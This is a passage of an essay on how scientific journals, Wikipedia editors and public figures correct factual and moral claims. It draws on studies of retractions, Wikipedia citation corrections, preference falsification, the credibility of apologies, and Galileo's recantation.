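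This penalty is social pressure, but it seems to respond to evidence. If a scientist faked one set of data, his other results deserve less trust, and other scientists can check them by repeating the experiments. Online critics are not always so careful. Felisa Wolfe-Simon left science after the attacks on the arsenic paper, although the editors of *Science* never accused her of fraud.

Such penalties also discourage people from correcting themselves. A laboratory with a fungus problem gets the same label as one that fabricated its results. The National Academies conclude that correction needs to lose its stigma and become a normal part of science.

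In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, Julia Rohrer and colleagues tried to make self-correction easier by inviting psychologists to write public statements about findings of their own that they no longer believed because of a mistake for which they took responsibility. They received only 13 statements from the whole field. In their survey of researchers from several disciplines, 44% said they had lost confidence in at least one of their published findings, and fewer than one in five of those had made it public (*Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, 2021). Some thought the finding was too obscure to matter, while others had nowhere suitable to publish a change of mind or worried about their coauthors. People who have had such doubts were probably more likely to answer the survey, so 44% may be too high.

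These scientists changed their minds privately and kept quiet, whereas Galileo publicly gave up a view he very probably still held. In science, then, failure to recant seems to be a bigger problem than insincere recantation.

### Papers withdrawn on moral grounds

Journals occasionally withdraw a paper after moral objections. These cases show how journals respond to complaints that are not solely about factual errors.

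In September 2017 *Third World Quarterly* published "The Case for Colonialism", in which the political scientist Bruce Gilley argued that Western colonialism had generally been beneficial and legitimate, and that some poor countries should consider bringing it back. Thousands of people signed petitions demanding a retraction, and fifteen members of the journal's editorial board resigned, complaining that the essay had not properly passed peer review. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, investigated and concluded that it had. Taylor & Francis still withdrew the essay, with Gilley's agreement, citing serious and credible threats of violence against the journal's editor.

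This withdrawal is almost no evidence that Gilley was wrong. Taylor & Francis did not claim to have found an error, and threats would have led it to withdraw a sound essay just as easily. Critics had raised factual objections, for example to how Gilley treated the death toll of colonial rule. Those objections may well be correct, but the withdrawal did not make them any stronger.

The paper on female mentors is less clear-cut. In November 2020 Bedoor AlShebli, Kinga Makovi and Talal Rahwan reported in *Nature Communications* that junior scientists, especially women, later had less influential careers when more of their mentors were women. They suggested that policies encouraging women to mentor women could hold women back. Many scientists were outraged, and thousands signed criticisms of the paper or shared them online. The journal asked independent experts to review the paper again, and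 the authors retracted it five weeks after publication.

The stated reason was methodological. AlShebli and her coauthors had counted senior scientists as mentors of the junior scientists they published with, and the new reviewers doubted that this measured mentorship. The authors accepted that this was a serious problem but maintained that their findings about coauthorship were still valid. They also expressed deep regret for the pain they had caused, which was a separate matter from the flaw in their measure.

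The objection to the measure was sound, since a senior coauthor may be someone in another country who supplied the samples rather than a mentor. But the journal's first reviewers had raised much the same objection before publication, and the editors published the paper anyway. Moral outrage therefore seems to have prompted the second review, although its findings were based on the flaw. A journal that works this way can have a high likelihood ratio.

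Selective scrutiny can still mislead people who read the whole literature, even if every retraction is correct. Suppose that 100 papers conclude that female mentors help women's careers and 100 conclude that they don't, and that 20 papers on each side have a fatal flaw. If outrage leads editors to examine 80% of the unwelcome papers and only 10% of the welcome ones, and they find every flaw in the papers they examine, they will retract 16 unwelcome papers and 2 welcome ones. A reader who counts the remaining papers will find 98 welcome ones and 84 unwelcome ones, although each side has 80 sound papers.

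In an August 2022 editorial, *Science must respect the dignity and rights of all humans*, the editors of *Nature Human Behaviour* wrote that the potential harm to a group can sometimes outweigh the benefit of publishing research about it. They reserved the right to ask for changes to such work, and in severe cases to refuse it or retract it after publication. Their main examples included content that assumes one group is inherently superior to another. Because the stated reason is harm, a retraction under this policy would not require anyone to show that the paper was mistaken.

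The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that readers would no longer know whether the editors had vetted an article for truth or for politics. The editors could answer much of this objection by stating the reason for each retraction. Journals already retract accurate papers for plagiarism or mistreatment of research subjects, and readers who see such a reason don't infer that the results are false. But stated reasons would not help with papers that the editors reject before publication, since nobody outside the journal sees those decisions. They would also fail if editors who disliked a conclusion found it easier to cite a weakness in the method, since most papers have one.

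### The likelihood ratio for retractions

The figures allow a rough estimate of how strongly a retraction indicates that something was wrong. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 papers deserve retraction and journals retract 12. Nobody knows how many of those 12 deserve it. If 11 do, a bad paper has a 5.5% chance of retraction (11 out of 200) and a good one about 0.01% (1 out of 9,800), so a bad paper is about 540 times as likely to be retracted. If only 6 do, the chances are 3% and 0.06%, and a bad paper is still about 49 times as likely to be retracted. Because good papers are so much more common than bad ones, the two chances would be close to equal only if almost all the retracted papers were good.

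The ratio for false conclusions must be lower, because many papers reach a false conclusion without any flaw that a journal would retract them for. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported the results of repeating 100 psychology studies. Only about 36% of the repetitions gave a statistically significant result, and journals did not retract the other studies for failing to repeat. Some of those studies may still have been right, because a repetition can fail through problems of its own. Suppose that 3,000 of the 10,000 papers have a false main conclusion, and that 9 of the 12 retracted papers are among them. The ratio is then 7, and journals have missed 2,991 false conclusions.

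Most of these inputs are guesses, but researchers could replace them with measurements. They could repeat the experiments from a random sample of retracted papers, at some expense. A computer can check for simple errors. Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked 97 million references in medical papers and found 4,046 that matched nothing in any database, according to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026). About 1 paper in 2,828 had at least one invented reference in 2023, and about 1 in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. The team did not have to wait for complaints, and whether a reference exists does not depend on what readers think of the paper.

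Even the paper on mentors could be checked in a similar way. Someone who thinks its authors gave in to outrage could ask a few thousand junior scientists who had mentored them, and compare the answers with the scientists' lists of coauthors. Historians can likewise check Gilley's death tolls. But they could agree on every figure and still dispute whether one country may rule another without its consent, and nobody on either side has proposed a test that would settle that dispute.

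## How Wikipedia revises facts and value-laden wording

Wikipedia's volunteers use the same tools to fix a wrong date as to replace "terrorist" with "militant". Factual and moral corrections can therefore be compared more fairly on Wikipedia than in journals, which have procedures for correcting figures but hardly any for correcting moral claims.

Whenever someone saves a change to an article, the software keeps the new version along with the time, the editor's account and usually a short explanation. Anyone can open this revision history and compare two versions. An editor who objects to a change can revert it, restoring the earlier text in a few seconds. Editors argue about the wording on the article's talk page. Administrators, who are volunteers with extra powers, can lock an article during an argument. Programs called bots also edit, mostly for chores such as repairing links and reverting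 obvious vandalism.

An article's edit history shows exactly what changed but often not why. Someone who deletes a sentence may have found out that it is false, may dislike it, or may just be shortening the paragraph.

### Citations of retracted papers

Retracted papers are a good test of how quickly Wikipedia drops a factual claim, because a journal has already announced the problem. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found 1,181 citations of retracted papers in English Wikipedia. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and 20.1% afterwards without any warning in the text. In the remaining 28.4%, the article mentioned the retraction from the start. The researchers suspect that editors who cite a paper after its retraction often work from an old PDF or copy the reference from another publication, and so miss the notice on the journal's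 website.

That left 845 citations that editors needed to correct, either by removing the citation or by adding a warning in the article's text. By October 2024 they had removed 464 and added warnings for 103, leaving 278 uncorrected. The median time to correction was 3.68 years, counting from the first day the paper was both retracted and cited. It was 228 days in the physical sciences, about five years in the health sciences, and more than seven years in the life sciences.

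The average time to correction is hard to calculate because nobody knows how long the uncorrected citations will last. One had already stood for more than 16 years. Leaving them out would make Wikipedia look faster at correcting citations than it is, so Shi and colleagues used survival analysis, which is common in medical trials where some patients are still alive at the end. They counted each uncorrected citation as having lasted at least until October 2024.

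The method estimates a hazard, which here is the rate at which editors correct the citations that are still uncorrected at a given time. Each feature of a citation multiplies the hazard by a number called the hazard ratio:

hazard = baseline hazard × ratio for one feature × ratio for the next, and so on

Suppose editors correct 10% of citations without a certain feature in a year. If that feature has a hazard ratio of 2.34, they correct about 22% of otherwise similar citations that have it.

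| Feature of the citation | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|
| RetractionBot has flagged it | 2.34 |
| The paper is free to read online | 1.68 |
| The article called the paper controversial when first citing it | 1.63 |
| The paper had more mentions on Twitter* | 1.62 |
| The article belongs to more categories* | 1.27 |
| Other academic papers had cited the paper more often* | 0.85 |

*For an increase of one standard deviation. The researchers found that the Twitter ratio shrinks over time.

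RetractionBot compares Wikipedia's references with the Retraction Watch Database and marks the retracted ones in each article's reference list. It can only flag citations that are still there when it checks, which could make flagged citations seem to take longer to correct. The researchers therefore counted each citation as unflagged until the day the bot marked it.

The number of people who had edited the article made no detectable difference, presumably because most of them don't check whether its footnotes are still sound. Editors were slower to correct citations of influential papers, perhaps because they hesitated to challenge them. At first they corrected citations of papers retracted for fraud or error no faster than citations of papers retracted for other reasons, such as plagiarism, although a gap opened up later, so they seem to respond first to the retraction itself and only later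 to the reason for it.

Some of the removals probably had nothing to do with the retraction. Of the 567 corrections, 83 happened before the journal retracted the paper, and the researchers left these out of the survival analysis. Some of those editors may have heard about doubts early, but others were probably just rewriting a passage, as some later editors must have been. Calculating a likelihood ratio would require measuring how often editors remove similar citations of sound papers. The higher rate after a bot flag is better evidence that editors were responding to the retraction.

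Laura Kurek, who studies Wikipedia at the University of Michigan, is fairly relaxed about these findings. In Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, she notes that retracted papers are less than 0.1% of the scientific papers Wikipedia cites, and says that Wikipedia "eventually gets it right". Shi replies that the share is small only because retractions are rare. Since journals retract few of the papers they should, Wikipedia must also cite many unsound papers that no bot can flag.

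Wikipedia repairs vandalism far more quickly. In 2004 Fernanda Viégas, Martin Wattenberg and Kushal Dave reported that when someone deleted most of an article, editors typically restored it within about three minutes. A bot called ClueBot NG now reverts much of the vandalism automatically. Its developers estimate that it catches about 40% of vandalism and wrongly reverts about 0.1% of good edits, which makes it about 400 times as likely to revert an act of vandalism as a good edit. Shi and colleagues cite research showing that when an anti-vandalism bot temporarily failed, editors took nearly twice as long to revert malicious edits.

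Vandalism is easy to recognise from the edit itself, and it appears at the top of a list of recent changes that volunteers and bots watch. When a paper is retracted, the Wikipedia article that cites it doesn't change, so somebody has to notice the retraction and update the article.

### What Wikipedia may say in its own voice

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires editors to describe disputes without taking part in them. In one of the policy's examples, editors should not write that genocide is evil, though they may report that a named person has called it the epitome of evil. Editors of an article on caning can likewise write that caned pupils learn no better, if good sources agree, and that many doctors condemn the practice, but they can't write that caning is wrong.

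Wikipedia therefore cannot openly correct a moral claim. If editors' moral views change, the change can appear only in how they label things, whom they credit with a claim and what they emphasise. In 2021, for example, the Hebrew Wikipedia renamed its article on Israel's occupation of the West Bank, replacing "occupation" with "rule".

Changes of emphasis are harder to see because every sentence may remain accurate. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, describes one in its report on Wikipedia, *Damage Done* (2026). According to Ynet's Hebrew news article about the report, *טבח ה-7 באוקטובר, חמאס ומשפחת ביבס*, three days after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, an editor moved most of the material on the group's antisemitism, use of human shields and human rights abuses from the main Hamas article to a separate one called "Criticism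 of Hamas". The main article was getting up to nearly a million views a day, while the separate one got a few thousand.

The ADL also reports that for 15 months one account kept restoring the word "reportedly" to the opening of the article on sexual violence during the attack, although at least four other editors had tried to remove it. In March 2024 a UN team had found reasonable grounds to believe that rape and other sexual violence occurred in several places. The ADL is not a neutral observer, since Wikipedia's editors restricted its use as a source on the conflict in 2024, partly because of complaints that it confuses criticism of Israel with antisemitism.

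Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu tried to measure such wording in *Is Wikipedia Biased?* (2012). They searched about 28,000 articles on American politics for phrases that members of one party in Congress used much more than members of the other, such as "death tax" for what Democrats called the "estate tax". Wikipedia's early articles leaned Democratic on average, and over about a decade the average moved towards the middle. But most articles' slant changed only slightly, and the average moved mainly because editors added new articles that leaned the other way.

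Greenstein and Zhu later compared 3,918 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica*. They found more slant in Wikipedia, but the difference was smaller where Wikipedia's editors had revised an article many times. So revision may reduce slant, although most articles get few revisions. Their measure treats the midpoint between the two parties as neutral, which suits a study of political balance. But if one party is right about something, an article that moves to the midpoint becomes less accurate.

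### The article on genocide in Gaza

*Genocide* is what Bernard Williams called a thick concept, because people who use the word both describe something and condemn it. In law, it means certain acts, such as killing, committed with intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group in whole or in part. Whether the word fits a particular war depends largely on facts, which an encyclopedia may state in its own voice. But an encyclopedia can't use the word without also condemning what it describes.

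Wikipedia editors started the article in December 2023 as "Allegations of genocide in the 2023 Israeli attack on Gaza" and renamed it "Gaza genocide" in 2024 after a long discussion. Semafor's *Wikipedia founder says ‘Gaza genocide’ page lacked neutrality* (2025) noted that by late 2025 the article described Israel's "ongoing, intentional, and systematic destruction of the Palestinian people" without attributing this to anyone. An administrator locked the article on 28 October.

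Five days later Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote on the talk page, saying that he was writing in a personal capacity. He said the article stated a "highly contested" claim as fact and needed immediate correction. He wanted it to report what governments, organisations and legal bodies on both sides said, and to keep its account of casualties and conduct separate from the legal question. An unfinished draft from The Signpost, a newspaper produced by Wikipedia volunteers, quotes much of the exchange. Wales feared the draft might mislead readers about his views.

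Wales later told GZERO Media that Wikipedia should report the views of people who call the war in Gaza a genocide and of people who deny that it is one, and should take a side only if agreement is nearly unanimous. He added that no major news organisation, including Reuters and the BBC, calls it a genocide in its own voice.

Many editors disagreed. One replied that volunteers had spent dozens of hours on the wording and that it represented their latest consensus. Another asked why Wikipedia should give the views of partisan governments and commentators the same weight as those of largely impartial UN bodies and human rights scholars. Wales answered that neutrality required it, since major governments, analysts and organisations were all part of the debate.

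By then a UN commission of inquiry had concluded that Israel was committing genocide. A letter from the Council on American–Islamic Relations, a Muslim civil rights group, defended the article and cited similar conclusions by Amnesty International and an association of genocide scholars (CAIR, 2025). Israel's government rejects the accusation and says it was fighting to destroy Hamas and free the hostages. Ehud Olmert, a former Israeli prime minister and a critic of the war, saw evidence of war crimes but not of genocide. The International Court of Justice had not ruled on South Africa's case against Israel.

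The editors disagreed about whether the word "genocide" applied and about how much agreement they needed before saying it did. None of them was defending genocide. Even if they had agreed on the death toll, they would still have had to decide whose opinion counts.

Wales's standard seems too strict if a government's denial is enough to keep a claim contested. English Wikipedia calls the Ottoman killing of Armenians a genocide in its own voice, although Turkey denies that it was one. Wales could reply that historians have had a century to study that case, whereas lawyers and scholars were still arguing about Gaza during the war. If his opponents' standard leaves editors to decide which experts are impartial, editors who already have a view of the war may choose those who agree with them. News organisations' caution doesn't settle the question either, since they may be avoiding complaints as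 much as waiting for evidence.

Wales quoted a rule that editors cannot override the neutrality policy by consensus. But editors judge by consensus whether a particular sentence complies with the policy. In September 2026 the article still opened with the same definition.

Some editors have argued that Wikipedia should wait for the International Court of Justice to rule. Its ruling would show how far a source can settle the matter. If the court finds that Israel committed genocide, these editors should accept the wording. If it finds otherwise, defenders of the wording will have to explain why the scholars' view should outweigh the court's.

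### How disputes end

A smaller dispute in the same affair ended quickly. Some news outlets reported that Wales had locked the article himself, but according to The Signpost, a spokesperson for the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, confirmed that he had not. Wikipedia logs who applied each lock and when, so the claim was easy to check. Editors can check whether a journal has retracted a paper almost as easily.

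Most articles never cause a serious fight. To measure conflict in *Dynamics of Conflicts in Wikipedia* (2012), Taha Yasseri and colleagues looked for pairs of editors who had reverted each other. They weighted each pair by the number of edits made by its less active member, added up the weights, and multiplied the total by the number of editors involved. A fight between two veterans therefore counts much more than a fight with a vandal who has made two edits.

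In some disputed articles the fighting eventually died down, while in others it stopped and restarted, or never stopped. A few editors did most of the fighting. A later study by Yasseri and others listed the most disputed articles in English, which included those on George W. Bush, anarchism and Muhammad, as well as a list of professional wrestlers. The measure doesn't show whether a dispute ended because someone found a good source or because someone got tired.

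Yasseri and colleagues also built a mathematical model in which editors with different opinions work on one article, and the article in turn influences their opinions. With a fixed group of editors, the simulated editors eventually agree. When new editors replace old ones quickly enough, the conflict can go on forever. Real editors may be more stubborn than simulated ones, but the model suggests that long disputes on Wikipedia restart partly because newcomers who weren't there for the last argument have no reason to feel bound by it.

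Wikipedia has a procedure for closing such arguments, called a request for comment. Editors state their positions and reasons, and often an uninvolved editor then decides the outcome. According to Jewish Journal, the decision depends on both how many editors take each side and how strong their policy arguments are. In 2024 editors used this procedure to decide whether another article should include Gaza as a genocide. Opponents said the accusation was too widely disputed and the court had not ruled. The editor who closed the discussion decided to include it, saying "it's not close", and dismissed the argument that scholars had not reached a conclusion.

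A majority with poor sources can lose, so the outcome doesn't depend only on the number of votes. But editors use similar discussions to decide which sources are reliable, as they did with the ADL, so an earlier vote can affect which arguments look strong in a later one. A vote can also end a discussion without changing anyone's mind. Ynet reports that in February 2025 Wikipedia froze debate for a year on a disputed passage about the aims of the Zionist movement. The freeze has ended and the main wording remains, perhaps because its critics failed to find better sources or because they moved on.

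Editors leaving Wikipedia can change its articles even more than votes do. In *Rule Ambiguity, Institutional Clashes, and Population Loss* (2023), the political scientist Sverrir Steinsson studied how English Wikipedia's articles on fringe topics, such as homeopathy, changed. Early versions often presented fringe ideas as respectable or gave both sides similar space. Later versions say plainly that the ideas are pseudoscience.

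Steinsson traces this to disputes over what neutrality meant. Some editors thought it required a sympathetic hearing for every side, while others thought it required articles to follow mainstream experts. The second group won important early disputes. Some of the losers became discouraged and left, and administrators banned others. With fewer opponents, the winners could apply their reading of the rules more widely, which drove out more dissenters.

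The result was an improvement, since medical evidence doesn't support homeopathy, but it could have happened without many editors changing their minds. The correction probably still tracked the truth, because Wikipedia's rules favour published research. Editors with better sources were more likely to win disputes, and those who won were more likely to stay.

The same process can make articles worse. On the Croatian Wikipedia, a small group of nationalist administrators drove out or blocked their opponents, and for years its articles played down the crimes of Croatia's fascist regime during the Second World War. Anyone who looked only at the revision history would have seen a dispute followed by agreement, much as with homeopathy.

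Banning an editor doesn't undo that editor's work. In January 2025 Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of volunteers, barred eight editors from articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict because of their conduct. Six had generally favoured the Palestinian side and two the Israeli side. The ADL checked 382 edits that one editor had made to six articles, including those on Israel, Hamas and Zionism. Wikipedia had first barred this editor from the topic and later banned them entirely, but 346 of the edits (91%) were still in place in August 2026.

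Ynet points out that this doesn't make the edits wrong. Hundreds of other people, many of them hostile to the banned editor's views, watch these articles, so some edits probably survived because they were well sourced. Others may have survived because nobody went back to check them. To find out which, reviewers could check a sample of the edits against their sources without knowing who made them.

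## Whether apologies and recantations report a changed belief

Wikipedia's article on homeopathy improved partly because some editors left, and those who stayed need not have changed their minds. A person's published opinions can also change while their beliefs stay the same. An apology from the columnist who defended caning would be evidence against caning only if he had really changed his mind and if people who change their minds about such things tend to move towards the truth. Economists have studied the first condition with models of why people say what they don't believe and experiments that compare private with public answers.

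### How public opinion can flip while beliefs stay put

In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) tries to explain why revolutions surprise nearly everyone. In the spring of 1978, even Ayatollah Khomeini privately told associates that the Shah of Iran would put down the protests, but the Shah fled the following January. Kuran argues that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak, so neither side knows how little support the government has.

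In his model, each person has a private preference, which is how they would vote in a secret ballot, and a public preference, which is what they tell others. They choose the public one by adding up two benefits:

benefit of a public stance = reputation gained by taking it + integrity kept by meaning it

The reputation part grows with the number of people who publicly take the same side, and the integrity part shrinks as the public stance moves away from the private preference. People ignore the effect of their stance on the outcome because one person hardly ever decides it.

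A simplified version shows how opinion can flip. Suppose 100 townspeople rate their private opposition to caning from 0 (firmly in favour) to 1 (firmly against). Twenty-five are at 0.9, 25 at 0.8, 30 at 0.6 and 20 at 0.3. Suppose the reputation gained from a stance equals the share of people expected to take it, and the integrity kept is 1 minus the distance between the public stance and the private view. Someone will then condemn caning only if their private opposition is greater than 1 minus the share they expect to condemn it.

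| Share expected to condemn caning | Private opposition needed | People who then condemn it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | above 1 | 0 |
| 5% | above 0.95 | 0 |
| 15% | above 0.85 | 25 |
| 25% | above 0.75 | 50 |
| 50% | above 0.5 | 80 |
| 80% | above 0.2 | 100 |

At first nobody condemns caning, although 80 of the 100 lean against it. If a rumour leads them to expect that 5% will speak out, nobody does. If they expect 15%, 25 people speak out, their example brings in 25 more, and soon the whole town condemns caning. Nobody's private opinion has changed. The last 20 to join still lean towards caning, so they start to falsify their preferences as the other 80 stop.

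The order in which people switch is therefore evidence of what they believe. The first to condemn caning are those who dislike it most, and the last switch only because almost nobody else still defends it. Kuran notes that some of the Shah's supporters in Iran stood by him at great risk even after he had fallen. If the model is right, a columnist who apologises while most of his readers still approve of caning probably means it, and one who waits until nobody approves may not.

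Kuran later gave a similar explanation of the East European revolutions of 1989 in *Now out of Never*. Such explanations are hard to test against history because, after a revolution, almost everyone has a reason to claim they always opposed the old government. His model also takes private preferences as given at any one moment, but over thirty years a columnist's beliefs could change as well as his incentives.

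An experiment in *Conformity and Silence* (Morales and Samahita, 2025) supports one part of the theory. Morales and Samahita asked American adults online whether they would let researchers post their opinions on race or gender on Twitter under their own names. People who learned that a large share of earlier participants had agreed to this were more willing to agree themselves, even though they weren't told what opinions those participants held.

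### An honest adviser whom nobody can believe

Being insincere makes Kuran's townspeople worse off. Stephen Morris leaves out this effect and reaches a bleaker result. In his example, a social scientist who is not racist has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She advises a policy maker who shares her aims and would want to know her conclusion. But racists also oppose affirmative action, so if she says what she thinks, he will consider it more likely that she is racist.

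Suppose the policy maker is 80% sure that the adviser is honest. An honest adviser follows her evidence, which points the right way 75% of the time, and a biased adviser always opposes the policy. If she opposes it and events prove her right, his confidence in her honesty still falls, to 75%, because a biased adviser was more likely than an honest one to oppose it. If events prove her wrong, it falls to 50%. If she supports the policy, it rises to 100%.

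She may care about this even if she isn't vain, because a policy maker who thinks she is racist will discount her advice on everything else. So she is tempted to support affirmative action whatever her evidence shows. The policy maker foresees this and stops learning much from her support, even when she means it. Biased advisers then have less reason to oppose the policy, since opposition damages their reputation and no longer persuades him. Morris (2001) proves in *Political Correctness* that if future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the policy maker learns nothing from the advice about either the policy or the adviser.

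Apologies can fail in the same way. If readers believe that only a cruel man would refuse to apologise for the caning column, then a kind man who still thinks he was right has a good reason to apologise. Readers who understand this will learn nothing from his apology about whether he has changed his mind.

The result depends on several assumptions. The adviser's evidence has to be what Morris calls "soft", meaning she can't show it to anyone. If she could later prove what she had seen, concern for her reputation could keep her honest. Her advice is also more likely to carry information if she dislikes lying for its own sake, or if the decision is important. Morris also finds that reputational pressure can help by leading biased advisers to give less biased advice. A moral opinion is usually soft in his sense, but the facts that people cite for it often aren't. For example, Thomas Clarkson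 could show Parliament the muster rolls of the slave ships.

### What students say when other students will see it

Luca Braghieri, an economist at Bocconi University, measured how much information public statements lose in practice. He surveyed 1,699 undergraduates at two University of California campuses, Santa Barbara in 2019 and 2022 and San Diego in 2023. The students rated, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed with statements on sensitive subjects, such as reparations for slavery and the removal of Confederate statues, and on less sensitive ones, such as import tariffs.

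A computer randomly assigned each student to answer in private or in public. According to *PC 3*, Braghieri's (2023) registration of the San Diego experiment, the private group read that their answers were completely anonymous, while the public group read that about 200 other students would see each person's answers. Students in the public group then saw their own first and last names on the screen.

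Students in the public group gave answers closer to what their campus considered acceptable, which was usually the liberal answer. Braghieri (2024), in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, calls this a wedge between private and public attitudes. The gap was small. According to the online appendix, it averaged about 0.13 standard deviations across the three waves and ranged from 0.11 to 0.33 points out of 10 on individual statements. Braghieri detected no gap on less controversial subjects. An earlier version of the paper, which used only the first wave, reported 0.24 standard deviations. Republicans and independents shifted more than Democrats.

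A gap like this doesn't always destroy information. If every student added one point in public, a reader could subtract one point and recover the private answers exactly. Readers lose information when students with different views give the same public answer, or when only some students exaggerate, so that a reader can't tell a sincere 8 from an inflated 6.

Nobody can observe private beliefs directly, so Braghieri tested how well students' private and public answers predicted other facts about them. In San Diego, he used the answers to predict who identified as a Democrat and who had given money to Athlete Ally, a group that campaigns for transgender women in women's sports. One measure of accuracy is the chance that the prediction ranks a randomly chosen Democrat above a randomly chosen non-Democrat. Guessing would score 0.5. Private answers scored 0.82 and public ones 0.75. For donations,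 the scores were 0.83 and 0.73.

His other measure was mutual information, the amount by which knowing someone's answer reduces uncertainty about these other facts. Suppose half the students are Democrats, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If private answers remove 0.3 bits and public answers remove 0.18, the public answers are 40% less informative. Orlando reports in *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university, that the actual loss was 30 to 50%.

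That leaves between 50% and 70% of the information. A reader who dismissed all the public answers as insincere would have lost at least as much information as the pressure had removed. But the students were answering a survey rather than apologising under attack. The columnist could be under much stronger pressure, which would make his apology less informative than their answers.

Harder thinking does not seem to explain why students who expected an audience answered differently, since it should have made their answers better predictors of their politics and donations, and they were worse predictors. A more important limitation is that Braghieri measured sincerity, not moral truth. A student who privately wants to keep the Confederate statues and publicly says otherwise misrepresents her view to her classmates, but her public position may still be right.

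Listeners can also misread public statements. In a second experiment, 656 students guessed what their peers had answered in private. Orlando reports that they tended to take public statements as authentic when nobody mentioned social pressure. By contrast, *Deliberative Discourse and Information Transmission Under Social Pressure* reports two online discussion experiments in which observers judged private opinion most accurately when the social incentives were strongest. Perhaps people discount statements made under obvious pressure but don't notice mild pressure. If so, readers are probably better at discounting a politician's forced apology than a colleague's polite agreement.

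### Penalties for speech

Morales and Samahita found a similar shift outside universities. In their experiments with 3,152 American adults in 2021 and 2023, people who knew their answers might appear online gave more left-leaning answers. Reading about people who had lost their jobs over social media posts made participants only slightly less willing to publish their opinions, possibly because they had heard such stories before. The difference was often not statistically significant.

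The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation, keeps the most detailed record of such penalties for academics. It counted more than 1,000 campaigns to punish American academics for their speech between 2000 and 2022. The annual number rose from 4 in 2000 to 145 in 2022. About two-thirds of the campaigns led to some penalty, and more than 200 academics lost their jobs. Roughly half the campaigns came from people to the academic's political left, and most of the rest came from people to the right. FIRE opposes these penalties. It relies largely on cases that became public, so it must miss many that did not.

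American colleges employ about 1.5 million teaching staff, so 145 campaigns a year reach about one in 10,000 of them. Yet Morales and Samahita cite a Cato Institute survey in which 62% of Americans said the political climate stopped them from saying things they believe. They also cite research finding that people generally exaggerate how common cancellation is. Exaggerated fear can still lead people to say things they don't believe, and one well-publicized dismissal may silence thousands. The number of penalties is therefore a poor guide to how much people falsify their opinions.

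The pressure can also change direction quickly. After a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, Reuters counted more than 600 Americans whom employers or officials had fired, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined for comments about his death, most of them critical of Kirk. A teacher who apologised that autumn for mocking him faced pressure from different people than a professor who apologised in 2020 for questioning affirmative action, but both had jobs to protect. Neither count shows how many of those who apologised meant it.

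### Apologies that cost something

Benjamin Ho, an economist at Vassar College, has a model of when an apology should be believed. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, apply it to a company whose customer has had a late ride. The customer can't tell whether the company is careless or the traffic was bad. If apologising is free, a careless company will do it as readily as a careful one, and the customer learns nothing. If it is costly, a company will apologise only when

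profit from keeping a customer × increase in the chance that she stays > cost of the apology

A careful company gains more from paying to keep its customers, because a careless company's customers will eventually find out what it is like and leave. The cost of an apology therefore discourages careless companies more than careful ones, which makes the apology credible. A cost that discouraged both equally would make apologies rarer but no more credible.

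The same reasoning applies to columnists. Suppose half of the columnists under attack have changed their minds. If apologising has no drawbacks and 90% of each half apologise, only half of the apologies are sincere. If apologising means losing loyal readers, perhaps 40% of those who have changed their minds will apologise and only 5% of the others. About 89% of the apologies are then sincere, but 60% of the columnists who have changed their minds say nothing, like the scientists who privately lose confidence in their findings.

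Halperin and colleagues tested the model on 1.5 million Uber customers. Customers who had a late trip and heard nothing from Uber spent 5 to 10% less than they otherwise would have. The researchers emailed some of these customers, chosen at random, an apology with or without a $5 coupon. An apology without a coupon had little effect and sometimes made things worse. An apology with a coupon raised later spending, and the benefit was still detectable after three months, even after subtracting the coupon's cost. The coupon also worked better straight after a bad ride than at a random time, so customers were responding to more than a discount.

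Uber's repeated apologies for late rides could backfire, especially when the company had promised to do better. Ho's model predicts this if customers treat an apology as a promise, because another late ride then breaks that promise. The same may happen to a newspaper that apologises every year for another cruel column.

The experiment shows what customers find convincing, not what they should find convincing. Customers received coupons at random, so getting one was no evidence that Uber was sorrier about that customer's ride than about anyone else's, yet those who got one spent more. People who want to appear sorry can presumably learn this too, and a rich company can buy credibility that a poor one can't afford. A late ride also doesn't involve much of a moral claim. Uber could send the coupon without admitting wrongdoing, and only that admission would correct a moral claim.

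The political scientist Richard Hanania tested apologies for controversial opinions in *Does Apologizing Work?* (2015). He chose two real controversies in which the speaker could plausibly be described as either apologising or standing firm. One was over the American politician Rand Paul's comments on civil rights law. The other was over a suggestion by Lawrence Summers, then the president of Harvard, that innate differences might partly explain why so few women held top science jobs. Survey participants read either a version in which the speaker apologised or one in which he stood firm.

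The apology made no detectable difference to whether people would vote for Paul. In Summers's case, women and liberals who read that he had apologised were more likely to say he should have faced negative consequences, perhaps because they took the apology as an admission of guilt or thought it made him look weak. Other groups reacted less or not at all.

If apologising doesn't help public figures, Ho's reasoning implies that we should trust their apologies more, because an insincere person would have no reason to apologise. But this holds only if public figures know that apologising doesn't help, and many think it does, as their advisers often tell them. Hanania also asked members of the public, whereas an apology may be aimed at an employer, a sponsor or a few angry colleagues. Two controversies are too few to settle whether apologies work for those audiences.

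### Galileo and Newton

When the Inquisition questioned Galileo in June 1633, he said that he had considered the Earth motionless ever since the Church warned him off the subject in 1616. In his *Dialogue*, published the year before, he had argued at length that it moves. His examiners threatened him with torture, and he repeated his answer. The next day they declared him "vehemently suspected of heresy", and he knelt and read out a statement abjuring the belief that the Earth moves. The judges sentenced him to prison, a sentence soon changed to house arrest for the rest of his life.

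Galileo's recantation is almost no evidence of what he believed, because nearly any man of 69 in his position would have read out the statement even if he hadn't changed his mind. The judges evidently didn't believe what he had told them about his opinions, but they wanted his statement anyway and had copies sent to professors of mathematics and philosophy. Other astronomers could learn from it what would happen to them if they defended Copernicus. The Earth does move, although the argument Galileo valued most, that its motion causes the tides, was wrong.

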